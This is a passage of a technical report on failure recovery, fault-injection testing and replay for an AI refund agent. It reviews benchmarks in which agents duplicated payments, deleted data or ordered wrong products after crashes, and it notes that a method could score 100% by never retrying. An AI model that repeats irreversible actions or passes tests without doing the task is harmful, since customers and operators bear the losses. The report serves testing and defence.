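| None | The payment service treats the second request as a new refund | $160 |
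| Idempotency key | The payment service recognises the key and returns the saved result | $80 |
| Reconciliation | The shop's software looks up the first refund and cancels the retry | $80 |

Without protection, the shop can try to reclaim the extra $80, but the customer may already have spent it. The shop's records may also be wrong. If low-level software repeats the request without sending it back through the gate, the daily total rises by only $80 while the shop pays out $160.

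An idempotency key is an identifier that the shop sends with the request so that the payment service carries it out only once. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes this method for the company's own payment service, and Adyen, another payment company, also offers it. The shop's software should create the key and save it in the write-ahead log before sending anything. If it creates a new key for the retry, the payment service cannot connect the two requests.

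Keys also expire. Stripe may delete a key once it is 24 hours old, and it then treats any request that reuses the key as new. If the reply gets lost on Friday and the agent retries on Monday, the customer could still receive $160. Stripe also returns an error if a request reuses a key but has different details. Other companies may have different rules, because *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a proposed internet standard by Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, was still a draft in October 2026.

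Reconciliation means checking the outside system's records to find out what happened. The shop's software searches the payment service's records for the refund, preferably by the shop's own reference number, since the customer may have received another $80 refund for a different item. A matching record confirms that the refund was made. If there is no match, the first request may still be in progress, and retrying without a key could then pay the customer twice.

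The two methods therefore work best together. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises retrying with the same key and the same details for up to 24 hours, then stopping and reconciling. Adyen also suggests webhooks, which are messages the payment service sends to the shop's server when something happens. A webhook could report the $80 payment even though the original reply never arrived. If the outcome is still unclear, the agent should open a ticket and take no further action on the refund.

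RAC would not solve this problem on its own. It would probably treat a timeout as a temporary error and retry the refund, and its published procedure neither adds a key nor checks with the payment service first. The refund tool would have to do both.

### Payments that a restored agent repeats

The same double payment can happen without a lost reply. At 10:00 the shop saves a snapshot of the agent with an $80 refund still pending. The agent pays the refund at 10:05, and its server crashes at 10:10. Staff restore the snapshot, which still lists the refund as pending, so the agent pays it again.

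An ordinary program would repeat the request exactly, but a language model writes it from scratch, and Wang and colleagues warn that a key calculated from the original text may not match the new version. For example, the first request might give the reason as "vase broken" and the second as "item arrived damaged". The shop should base the key on facts that stay the same, such as the order and claim numbers. If the restored agent then proposes $75 instead of $80, a service like Stripe's will return an error, which shows that somebody needs to reconcile the two amounts.

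This is a known weakness of current software for building agents. Wang and colleagues cite security research that found five kinds of failure across five of these frameworks and demonstrated a double payment. They also describe ACRFence, a prototype that logs irreversible effects. When an agent returns to an earlier point, ACRFence makes it either reuse the recorded result or start an explicitly separate course of action.

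Restoring a snapshot can also bring back permissions the agent has already used. If a colleague approved a $250 refund at 9:55 and the agent used the approval at 10:05, an agent restored from a snapshot taken between those times has an approval that appears unused. The single-use permissions in He and Yu's design would stop a second payment, provided the record of used permissions was not part of the snapshot.

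The same goes for the daily total. Suppose it was $500 in the snapshot and $4,500 at the time of the crash. If staff restore the old total too, the gate will allow another $4,500, and the agent could pay out $9,000 in a day without approval. The shop should keep the payment log, the used approvals and the daily total separate from the agent's memory, and check them against the payment service before the agent resumes.

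### How much to lose and how long to wait

Organizations usually set two targets for recovery. The recovery-point objective is the largest amount of recent data they are willing to lose, measured in time. With an objective of one hour, the newest usable copy must never be more than an hour old. The recovery-time objective is the longest they are willing to wait for the system to work again.

PocketOS's three-month-old backup and its wait of more than 30 hours would each have missed almost any target that a car-rental business might set.

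The refund agent needs different targets for different data. If it handles 100 refunds a day, losing an hour of its notes affects about four customers on average, who may have to explain their problem again. The shop might accept that, but it shouldn't accept losing even a minute of the payment log, because a missing entry could lead to a second payment. Before sending each refund, the software therefore has to store the log entry somewhere that would survive the loss of the agent's server.

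A recovery time of four hours might be acceptable, since the gate fails closed and staff can pay urgent refunds by hand. But that time has to include noticing the fault and checking refunds, as well as restoring the agent. Suppose it takes an hour to notice the fault and stop payments, and 20 minutes to restore the agent. If staff then compare 100 refunds with the payment service's records at two minutes each, they need another three hours and 20 minutes. The total is four hours and 40 minutes, so the shop would miss its target. Automating the comparison would save far more time than buying faster backup storage.

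## Injecting failures to test rollback

The recovery time of four hours and 40 minutes is only a calculation. To find out what would really happen, the shop has to use failure injection, which means triggering a chosen fault at a chosen moment and watching how the system recovers.

Reports of real failures are a poor substitute for injected ones, because people rarely report failures that end well. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected 128 public reports of recovery features in use, covering 38 coding agents and similar systems. 19 reports described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure. Rollback fully recovered the run in one report out of 15. In another, a user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved work. But 98 of the 128 reports were based only on GitHub issues, which people mostly file when something breaks, so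 the figures do not show how often rollback fails in general.

Researchers have done little work on rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works about agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 27 offered any form of rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required, although the survey mentions two recent attempts to measure recovery.

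The figure of 27 is approximate. When a second coder checked about half of the works, the two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 that at least one had marked as offering rollback. The count also combines restoring an agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. The refund agent most needs the last, which Ding and colleagues believe is the rarest.

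### Choosing the fault and the moment

The same fault can be harmless or expensive depending on when it happens. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, distinguish five moments, which would look like this for an $80 refund:

| When the fault happens | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Before the effect | The request never reaches the payment service | Send it again |
| During the effect | The payment service records the refund but crashes before moving the money | Find out which steps happened, then finish or undo them |
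| After the effect, before confirmation | The customer receives the money, but the reply gets lost | Look up the refund, or retry with the same idempotency key |
| After confirmation, before the agent saves it | The reply arrives, but the shop's server crashes before logging it | Look up the refund and complete the log |
| During compensation | The connection drops while the shop is reclaiming a mistaken refund | Find out whether the claim exists before making another |

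To inject these faults, the tester can put a small program between the shop's software and the payment service's test account. To simulate a lost reply, the program passes the request on, waits until the refund appears in the test account, and then discards the reply. Simply telling the agent that its request timed out would not test the same thing, because no money would have moved and a second request would do no harm.

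The program should also log each stage, because without a log, a fault that never happened can look like a perfect recovery. The benchmark in *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) records when the service accepts a request, starts work, completes the effect and creates a reply, and when the test software drops that reply. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) ran 500 trials with lost or delayed replies on each of two computers, then found no record proving that the faults had occurred as planned. Xu classed all the trials as unknown and ran a new set with better records.

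### A matched run without the fault

An agent can fail a recovery test because it cannot do the task. In UndoBench, agents failed one of the storage tasks in all 240 attempts made without an injected fault, so their failures on that task with a fault cannot be used to measure recovery.

The tester should therefore run every trial twice from the same starting state, once with the fault and once without. Sah and colleagues then calculate recovery given competence:

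recovery given competence = pairs in which both runs succeed / pairs in which the fault-free run succeeds

Suppose the shop runs 100 pairs. The agent completes the fault-free run in 80 pairs and recovers from the fault in 40 of those 80. In five other pairs, it succeeds despite the fault, though the fault-free run happened to fail. The raw success rate with faults is 45%, but recovery given competence is 40/80, or 50%. If the shop improved the agent's ordinary work without changing its recovery, the raw rate would probably rise while recovery given competence stayed about the same.

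The two runs are never perfectly matched, because a language model can act differently on identical inputs. Repeating each pair of runs reduces this problem.

### An oracle outside the agent

The test oracle should check each trial against the payment service's own records, because the agent's log is itself under test and may be wrong after a crash.

Checking only the final state is not enough either, because it can miss repeated actions. If an agent sets a ticket to "urgent" twice, the ticket looks the same as it would after one change, but the staff on duty may have received two alarms. Sah and colleagues therefore check both the final state and the full history of effects. General benchmarks can miss such repeats. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) cites a study in which the scoring program of τ²-bench, the benchmark used in the airline experiment, accepted a duplicated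 refund.

Duplicates are only part of the damage. Trofimov and Novikov studied failures that nobody had injected, in a simulated set of everyday apps called AppWorld. Agents there write blocks of code that can each make several changes, and a block sometimes crashes after making only some of them. In 30 of 143 such cases, the agent then did harm that remained at the end. After adjusting for how they sampled the cases, Trofimov and Novikov estimated the rate at about 25% (95% confidence interval 16% to 34%).

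In 20 of the 30 cases, the agent repeated an earlier effect. In the other ten, it deleted something or did something new and wrong, such as ordering the wrong product. In the wider sample, an automatic search for repeated calls caught 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all harmful cases. An oracle for the refund agent should therefore compare what happened with what the customer was owed, not just look for second payments. Nearly all the confirmed cases came from one shopping app. There were also no matched runs without the crash, so some of the wrong orders may have been mistakes the agent would have made anyway.

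Oracles need testing too. Trofimov and Novikov checked theirs against known changes and found that an early version missed every change to a shopping cart because it skipped large database tables. Sah and colleagues tested their oracles on 72 invented outcomes, including duplicated, missing and misordered effects, and the oracles classified all 72 correctly.

### What to measure

Besides recovery given competence, a tester can count four kinds of bad outcome and time the recovery.

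| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate effect | An effect happens more often than it should | The customer receives $80 twice |
| Missing effect | A required effect never happens | The run ends and the customer has no money |
| Orphaned effect | An effect happens, but the system's own log has no final entry for it | The payment service shows a refund that the shop's log does not show as paid |
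| Unresolved outcome | The system still has no final answer after trying to recover | The shop cannot tell whether the customer has the money |
| Time to recover | The time from the start of recovery to a final result | Staff settle the refund 20 minutes after they begin |

Rates of duplicates and unfinished work have to be reported together, because an agent that gives up after every fault will never cause a duplicate. In one of UndoBench's tests, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, caused duplicates in 51% of trials and left required work undone in 31%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash caused duplicates more often, in 66% of trials, but left required work undone in only 18%.

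Recovery times can mislead in a similar way. Xu measures recovery time from when recovery begins and includes only successful recoveries. By that definition, a shop that took three hours to notice a fault and 20 minutes to fix it would report 20 minutes, and it would leave out any refund that was never settled. The shop should measure its four-hour target from when the fault occurs and report unsettled cases separately.

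### UndoBench

Sah and colleagues built 36 business software tasks, such as renewing a subscription, sending a wire transfer and updating a database. They reserved 12 for the main test, published in October 2026. In every faulty run, the action took effect but the reply got lost.

Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, attempted each of 12 tasks 20 times with every combination of two agent frameworks and three recovery methods, for a total of 2,880 pairs of runs. The agents completed 83.5% of the fault-free runs, but they recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of the pairs where they had completed the fault-free run.

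| Recovery method | Recovery given competence | Trials with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Naive retry, up to three times | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Retry with a local journal | 43.9% | 51.7% |

The journal was a restricted version of Sah and colleagues' own system. It recorded each call but could not query the outside service to check whether the call had taken effect, so it did little better than naive retry.

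Idempotency keys raised recovery by 10.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 24.2. That interval is very wide for 960 pairs per method, but the pairs covered only 12 tasks, and repeated runs of a task tend to end the same way.

All 86 extra recoveries came from three tasks. To calculate the interval, Sah and colleagues repeatedly drew 12 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and worked out the gain for each draw. About 3% of draws contain none of those three tasks (0.75^12 ≈ 0.03), so their gain is zero. That is enough to put the lower end of a 95% interval at zero. More runs of the same tasks would hardly change this, but more tasks would.

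Only three of the 12 services recognised the keys, so the keys were not the problem. Two of those three handled payments, and their recovery rose to 100%, from 40% in one and 65% in the other.

Sah and colleagues later made all 12 services recognise keys and repeated the test with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. Recovery reached 97.2%, up from 33.2% for the same models when most services ignored the keys. None of the 960 faulty runs produced a duplicate, and invalid model responses accounted for the remaining 21 failures. This makes the payment service's handling of keys one of the first things for the shop to test.

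These two commercial models recovered less often than the small ones. They completed about 79% of fault-free runs, but their recovery given competence was 21.5% with naive retry, so being good at ordinary tasks does not seem to make a model careful about retrying them.

On four of the tasks, Sah and colleagues could also vary the moment of the fault:

| Recovery method | Before the effect | During it | After it, before confirmation |
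|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Retry with a local journal | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check first, then retry if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

If a failure occurs before the effect, a plain retry works as well as anything else. For failures during the effect, only checking before retrying helped, and only on one task, where the agent could see that half of the work was done and complete the rest. On another task, a leftover lock file blocked every further change. The agent needs to be able to repair a half-finished effect as well as see it.

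The high scores for checking first should be read with some caution. Sah and colleagues added this method after the main study. In the lost-reply test on all 12 tasks, it could not see the outcome of seven, so it did not retry them. It scored 100% on those seven because the effect had already happened every time. A shop that tested only lost replies would give full marks to an agent that never retries, and that agent would leave customers unpaid whenever a request failed to arrive. Tests should therefore include both lost replies and requests that fail to arrive, without letting the agent know which fault it faces.

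### Idempotency Is Not Recovery

In a November 2026 study, Xu examined the software around the agent more closely. Xu built a system that checks permissions, logs each action before and after it happens, sends idempotency keys, reconciles with the outside service after a crash, and seals its records against tampering. Xu then compared it with three simpler systems and three versions of it that each lacked one part.

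The ten classes of fault included crashes at several points, lost replies, repeated requests, invalid permissions, failures to save evidence and altered records. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. A database separate from the system's own log recorded what happened.

| Version | Repeated effects | Orphaned effects | Ambiguous outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three simpler systems | 117 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
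| Full system | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Full system without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Full system without its action log | 0 of 300 | 170 of 170 | 0 of 100 |

The totals differ because each comparison used the faults relevant to it. An outcome is ambiguous when the system cannot determine whether the effect happened.

The third row, the version without reconciliation, explains the paper's title. No effect happened twice, but after every crash that followed an effect, the system could not determine whether the effect had happened. A shop in that position would have paid its customer the right amount but been unable to confirm it. The version without an action log reported no ambiguity, but it also kept no record that would have marked an action as unfinished.

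In the follow-up trials with lost or delayed replies, the simpler systems repeated 66 of 100 effects. The other 34 trials all changed the status of a case, and the target rejected the second request because the case no longer had its old status. A refund service could use the same protection by refusing to pay any claim already marked "refunded".

Successful recoveries were quick. In trials devoted to restarts, the full system recovered in all 138 applicable cases, with a median time of 1.09 seconds on Windows and 0.28 on Linux. But it was slower in normal operation, handling 3 actions per second on Windows, compared with 21 for the simplest system. The slowdown could matter to a stock exchange but should not matter to the shop, which makes about 100 refunds a day.

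The full system also does not mark an action as finished until it has saved the evidence. When Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. Leaving actions unresolved is defensible for payments, provided that somebody receives a ticket for each one.

The evidence is narrower than the number of trials suggests. Xu recorded 96 model responses to 24 cases in advance and reused them throughout, so no model had to react to a fault. The Windows and Linux results match closely, but they come from the same program with the same inputs. Xu also wrote the system, the target and the oracle, and has not published the code. The study provides good evidence about what each part of the design does, but little about how often a real agent would recover.

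### Atomix

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, first released in February 2026) tests a system of the same name that groups an agent's actions and holds back irreversible ones, such as emails, until the whole group can go ahead. The tests used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on customer-service tasks for a simulated shop. Each tool call had a fixed chance of failing in one of five ways, including lost replies, duplicate deliveries and failures during compensation, when the system tries to undo earlier actions. A run was a clean success if the agent finished the task and left no duplicates or failed compensations behind.

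| Method | No faults (10 runs) | 10% fault rate (30 runs) | 30% fault rate (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Saga-style compensation | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| No protection | 50% | 27% | 0% |

Four other methods scored 3% to 7% at the highest fault rate. Checkpoint replay, which restores an earlier state of the agent's work and continues from there, did almost as well as Atomix, with 16 successes against 17 at the 30% rate. In a larger test with 114 runs each, Atomix scored 59% and checkpoint replay 54%, a difference that could still be due to chance.

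The difference between the two methods was much clearer with emails. Mohammadi and colleagues created 500 situations in which an agent had prepared an email that it should not send. Atomix sent none of them, checkpoint replay sent 200, and saga-style compensation sent 400. All the methods sent the 500 emails that they should have sent. But when the testers mislabeled the email tool, so that Atomix did not treat it as irreversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 unwanted emails. The shop's labels for its four tools therefore need testing as well.

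The Atomix experiment is also the only one of the three to test failures during compensation. With compensations set to fail 30% of the time, Atomix correctly reported in all 600 trials whether anything remained to clean up. When the testers switched off that part of the system, it reported 36 unfinished cases as clean.

The headline figures are hard to interpret for two reasons. Atomix scored higher with some faults than with none, which is almost certainly chance, since ten fault-free runs are too few to show how well the agent normally performs. The faults were also independent of one another, while real outages tend to affect many calls in a row. When Mohammadi and colleagues made faults arrive in groups of three, at a similar overall rate to the 10% test, Atomix succeeded in 67% of runs and an agent with no protection in 60%, so Atomix's lead shrank from 46 percentage points to 7.

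### Comparing the results

Lost replies were dangerous in all three experiments. In UndoBench, the commercial models with naive retry recovered 78% of the time when the fault came before the effect and 21% when it came after. Xu's simpler systems repeated two-thirds of the effects whose replies were lost. In *Atomix*, an agent with no protection had a clean success rate of 73% when the only faults were duplicate deliveries, but 30% when the only faults were lost replies. If the shop has time to inject only one fault, it should discard a reply after a payment.

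UndoBench and Xu's study also both indicate that an agent's own notes are not enough. The journal in UndoBench had no access to the outside service and barely helped. Xu's system kept a thorough log, but after a crash it still could not determine what had happened without reconciliation.

The systems can't be ranked by their headline percentages because these were measured differently. Atomix's 57% counts ordinary task failures as failures, while UndoBench's 46.7% excludes them. Xu's system recovered in all 300 trials of one comparison, but those trials ran without a model.

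None of the experiments used the strongest models available in late 2026. A stronger model might check before retrying, but the results from the commercial models in UndoBench are a reason not to assume so. The services were simulated, and a simulated payment service may keep idempotency keys forever, while a real one may delete them after a day. UndoBench injected one fault per run and Xu studied each class of fault separately, so neither shows what happens when the payment service fails while the shop is restoring its own server. Each study included a system designed by its own researchers. None of the studies tested the people who would have to notice the fault and decide what to do.

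### A drill for the refund agent

The shop can cover most of these gaps by running its own drill on the payment service's test account. Each trial starts with a customer who is owed one $80 refund, unless the table gives another number.

| Injected fault | Required result |
|---|---|
| The request never reaches the payment service | One $80 refund |
| The payment service leaves the refund pending | No second request, and a ticket after one hour |
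| The payment service pays, but the reply gets lost | One $80 refund, which the log shows as paid |
| The shop's server crashes before logging the reply | One $80 refund, which the log shows as paid |
| Staff restore a snapshot from before the payment | One $80 refund, and a daily total that matches the payment service |
| A reply gets lost and the agent tries again 25 hours later | One $80 refund |
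| The connection drops while the shop reclaims a mistaken refund | At most one claim, and a ticket |
| The log stops accepting entries | No new payments |
| The payment service stops replying for ten minutes during 20 refunds | Each customer receives one refund |
| No fault, but the customer is owed $80 for each of two vases | Two $80 refunds |

The last trial detects a system that avoids duplicates by blocking legitimate payments. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that treating any two calls with the same contents as the same action would have caught all the harmful actions in 14 to 18 of their 30 harmful recoveries, but in 30 cases it would also have matched actions that the task required. Letting the model choose the keys did not help either, because in a small pilot it often gave the same action a new key when it retried.

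One duplicate payment or one missing payment without a ticket should fail the drill. An unresolved refund can pass if the agent has opened a ticket and stopped, since a person can then settle it. Every log entry should match the payment service's records by the end, and recovery should finish less than four hours after the fault.

Running each trial once would catch only consistent faults. The shop can test the software beneath the agent without running the agent itself by feeding in recorded refund proposals, as Xu did, and varying the amount, the order and the timing of the fault. If 300 independent trials produce no duplicate, the shop can claim with 95% confidence that the duplicate rate is below 1% for those kinds of fault. A smaller set of trials should use the live agent, because recorded proposals don't show how the model reacts to a timeout.

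A sensible schedule would run the automated trials after every change to the model, prompt, tools or rules, and also every week, because the payment service may change without the shop noticing. Every three months, staff should carry out and time a full recovery, in which they stop payments, restore the agent and compare 100 refunds with the payment service's records. This would show whether the comparison really takes two minutes per refund.

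How much more the shop should spend on testing depends on how often faults occur in production, which fault injection cannot measure. If one reply in 1,000 gets lost, the shop would face about 36 lost replies a year. If each one caused a duplicate $80 refund, the yearly loss would be about $2,900, which justifies automated tests but not a dedicated team. A single outage that duplicated 50 refunds in an afternoon would cost $4,000, so the ten-minute outage trial may be the most valuable after the lost-reply trial.

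The shop should keep a record of every trial, including failures. For a lost reply, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Model, prompt, tools and rules, saved as one numbered release |
| Starting state | One order, $80 owed, $500 already paid out that day |
| Matched run without a fault | One $80 refund |
| Fault | Reply discarded after payment |
| Proof of the fault | Refund appears in the test account at 10:05:02; test program discards the reply at 10:05:03 |
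| Payment service's records | One $80 refund |
| Shop's log | "About to refund $80" at 10:05:01; "paid" at 10:09:03, after reconciliation |
| Daily total afterwards | $580 |
| Time from fault to recovery | Four minutes |
| Verdict | Pass, from a program that compares the payment service's records with the amount owed |

If the proof of the fault is missing, the verdict should be "void", and the tester should run the trial again.

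## Replaying recorded inputs

Failure injection tests the refund agent in situations that a tester has chosen. The shop can also test it on requests it has already handled, by running the agent again on the recorded inputs and comparing the new run with the old one. This is input replay. It can reveal what an update has changed, and it can help to explain a failure. (Recomputing a gate's old verdict is a simpler job, because it does not involve the model.)

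The main difficulty is that a second run often differs from the first even when nobody has changed anything. The shop therefore has to know how much the agent varies on its own before it can blame a difference on an update.

### What to record

The record needs to contain everything that could have influenced the run.

| Item | Example for an $80 refund | What happens in a replay without it |
|---|---|---|
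| Input | The customer's message and photographs | The agent judges a different claim |
| Model and settings | Exact model version, temperature, reasoning effort | A change of model looks like random variation |
| Prompt and agent software | The numbered release | A change of wording looks like a change in the model |
| Tool results | The order as the agent read it | The agent reads today's version of the order |
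| Clock | Day 29 of a 30-day return period | The agent refuses the claim as too late |
| Random state | The draw that picks refunds for a spot check | A different refund goes to staff |

Most of the data needed for replay passes between the agent's software and either the model or a tool, so the software can save it. *AgentRewind* (2026), a system that returns an agent to an earlier point in its work, keeps one record for each call. For a model call, the record holds the messages, the settings, the descriptions of the available tools and the reply. For a tool call, it holds the tool's name, the arguments, the result and any error.

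The recorded settings have to be the ones the software actually sent. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes experiments at IBM whose logs listed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models. (Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word.) But the requests had left the setting out, so the models ran on Anthropic's default.

Recording the model's name alone is not enough either. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, none of which would have shown up in logs that recorded only the model's name. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort and told the model to write less. A bug also kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour.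 Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and finding the bug took more than a week, partly because an unrelated change hid it in most sessions.

*An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore ties each run to a longer list, which includes the versions of the program that interprets the model's replies and the program that evaluates the outcome. It identifies prompts by a hash, a short code calculated from the text. A hash can reveal that a prompt has changed but not what changed, so the shop should keep the text as well.

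### Live tools and frozen tools

In a live rerun, the agent calls the real tools again. In a replay against frozen tools, the software gives it the recorded results instead.

Suppose the agent refunded $80 for a broken vase in March, and the shop reruns the case in June. With live tools, the agent sees that the shop has already refunded the order and refuses to do so again. That is the right answer in June, but it doesn't show whether the agent has changed. With frozen tools, the agent sees the order as it stood in March, so the shop can compare the two decisions.

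A live rerun could also pay the customer again, so the shop has to block the refund and message tools or connect them to test accounts. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder with separate replay permissions, so an operator can let the agent read from real systems without letting it change data or affect the outside world.

Recorded results cannot test a change to the tools. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lets the tester choose which parts of a recorded run to execute with new code. In one of its six recorded incidents, an agent issued a refund whose amount came from the order number. The repaired refund tool caps the amount. If the whole run comes from the record, the tool never executes, and the replay returns the same bad refund with or without the cap. If only the model's first reply comes from the record, the new tool receives the bad amount, and the replay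 tests whether the cap blocks it.

They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, much like the mutants used to test a gate's rules. Replays that ran the tool live caught 51, including every change that would have let the recorded unsafe action through. Replays that took everything from the record caught none. Of the other 141 changes, 110 made no difference with the recorded input. For instance, a refund far above the cap gets the same result whether the rule uses "above" or "at least", so tests around $100 and $1,000 are still needed alongside replays of old incidents. The experiment used simulated models, so it shows only that the method works when the model's part is perfectly repeatable.

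### Requests the record cannot answer

A replayed agent may request something the original run did not, such as the customer's previous order. The record has no result for that request, so the shop needs a rule for handling such cases before the replay starts.

The safest rule is to stop and report the difference, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system does by default. It also reports a failure if a recorded result is still unused at the end, because the agent has skipped something it did before. A permissive mode continues with a warning, but some model calls may then go to the real provider.

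A replay can also invent an answer. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel-planning agents, has a language model write a plausible result based on the eight most similar recorded calls, and logs these results separately from real ones. Inventing a result is reasonable when a search spells a city's name differently, but an invented customer order could decide whether someone gets a refund.

The refund agent needs only one tool that reads data. The shop could answer new lookups from a copy of its orders as they stood on the day of the recorded run, and stop the replay at any other unmatched call. It should investigate these stops rather than count them as failures, because reading the customer's previous order may be an improvement.

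The replay software also has to match calls to recorded results by their arguments. Chawla and Koul's system returns each tool's results in the sequence they were recorded. It raises an error if the number of calls changes, but not if their sequence does. An agent that looks up two customer orders in the reverse sequence could therefore receive each order's details under the other's number.

When the model changes, a run can diverge from the recorded one almost immediately. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) stopped coding agents 30% of the way through a task, rebuilt their working environment and let another model continue. The next action differed from the recorded one in about three-quarters of cases. On average, only 3% to 8% of the old run's remaining actions came before the first difference. Both models were small and solved almost none of the tasks, so the figures may not apply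 to stronger ones. Still, recorded answers are unlikely to be enough to test a new model. The test will need a simulated shop that can respond to whatever the model does.

Some of the divergence occurs even without the switch. When Gonuguntla let the same model continue at temperature zero, the first difference appeared after 27% of the remaining actions for one model and 74% for the other.

### Why identical inputs give different outputs

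Identical requests to a model often produce different answers, even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word).

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains the main reason a replayed input can produce a different output. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

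The differences begin with rounding. A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can affect its result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The programs that do the model's arithmetic, called kernels, split up sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The same request may therefore produce slightly different numbers at quiet and busy times. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which ranks first, and every later token then builds on a different text.

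The lab found that the kernels give identical results when they process exactly the same batch again. The unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, which many engineers had blamed, therefore does not explain why results vary in ordinary use.

The lab then wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and with them all 1,000 answers were identical. The new kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the new kernels, and 42 after some improvement.

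Later measurements suggest that the slowdown can be larger. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that such kernels reduced server throughput by up to 74%. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output cut the speed of a batch of 11 by 56%, because all 11 requests had to use the slower kernels. Zhao and colleagues instead kept the ordinary kernels and fixed the batch size, adding empty places when there were too few requests. This raised throughput by 15% to 324% compared with the slower kernels.

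*Vosti* (2026) points out that even with better kernels, the parts of the server that schedule requests and reuse earlier work have to give the kernels the same inputs each time. Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only on the same hardware and software, so a replay a year later could still differ if either has changed.

A team that rents its model from another company has little control over whether a run can be replayed exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) warn in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that exact replay may be unavailable for hosted models, and it was unavailable on the one service they tried. The practical alternative is to run each case several times and measure the variation.

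### Hidden state in the environment

Replays can also differ when no model is involved. Liu and Lu (2026) studied this in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, using programs that an older OpenAI model had written to carry out tasks in AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday apps. 71 of the model's runs had failed. Liu and Lu executed the same programs again without calling the model, so any difference had to come from the environment or the software around it.

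They replayed each run with the settings declared for the original, including its random seed, which is the starting point for a program's sequence of random numbers. They also tried resetting the random number generator to that seed before every step. A run counted as reproduced only if it matched the original in two separate attempts.

| What had to match the original | Declared settings | Generator reset before every step |
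|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

One run never finished within the time allowed, so nobody knows whether its final state would have matched.

The gap of 26 runs almost disappears when printed output is ignored. In 25 runs, the first mismatch was in text about when a login token would expire, and 24 of those runs ended with the same database changes and verdict as the original. Ignoring such text is safe when the program's actions are fixed, but riskier with a live agent, which may react to the text.

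The remaining gap of four runs comes from real differences in the data, including stored text messages and password reset codes. The scoring program did not check these differences, so the verdict was the same.

A replay that passes every check can still differ from the original run in ways that matter later. Liu and Lu took one run that matched under both methods and asked each copy to send a password reset code. Both copies gave the same response but stored different data, because their random number generators had reached different positions. In another test, one copy still accepted a login token that the other had cancelled.

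The study covers one old version of AppWorld and one old model, so its percentages are weak evidence about other systems. Resetting the generator made the replays match, but this does not prove that the original software worked that way.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp, who work at Salesforce, found a similar problem with snapshots. In a test environment where tools sometimes fail at random, they restored five copies of each of 24 saved states. The copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not saved the position in the random sequence, and restoring it made all 24 agree with the original. The final score was the same throughout, so a test that checked only the outcome would have missed the fault. The shop should therefore compare replays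 with the original run, not just with each other.

### What counts as the same run

Whether two runs agree depends on how closely somebody compares them. Khatchadourian distinguishes several levels, which would look like this for the refund agent:

| Level of comparison | A difference it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Decision | One run pays the refund and the other refuses it |
| Set of tools | Only one run reads the order before paying |
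| Order of tools | One run tells the customer about the refund before paying it |
| Arguments | One run pays $80 and the other $75 |
| Results | Both runs read the same order but receive a different delivery date |

Runs that use the same tools in the same order must also use the same set of tools, but they can still reach different decisions.

Khatchadourian summarises repeated runs with a unanimity rate. For each case, U is 1 if every run agrees at the chosen level and 0 otherwise. The unanimity rate is the average of U over all cases.

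This rate falls as the number of runs rises. If an agent makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that k independent runs all agree is

0.9^k + 0.1^k

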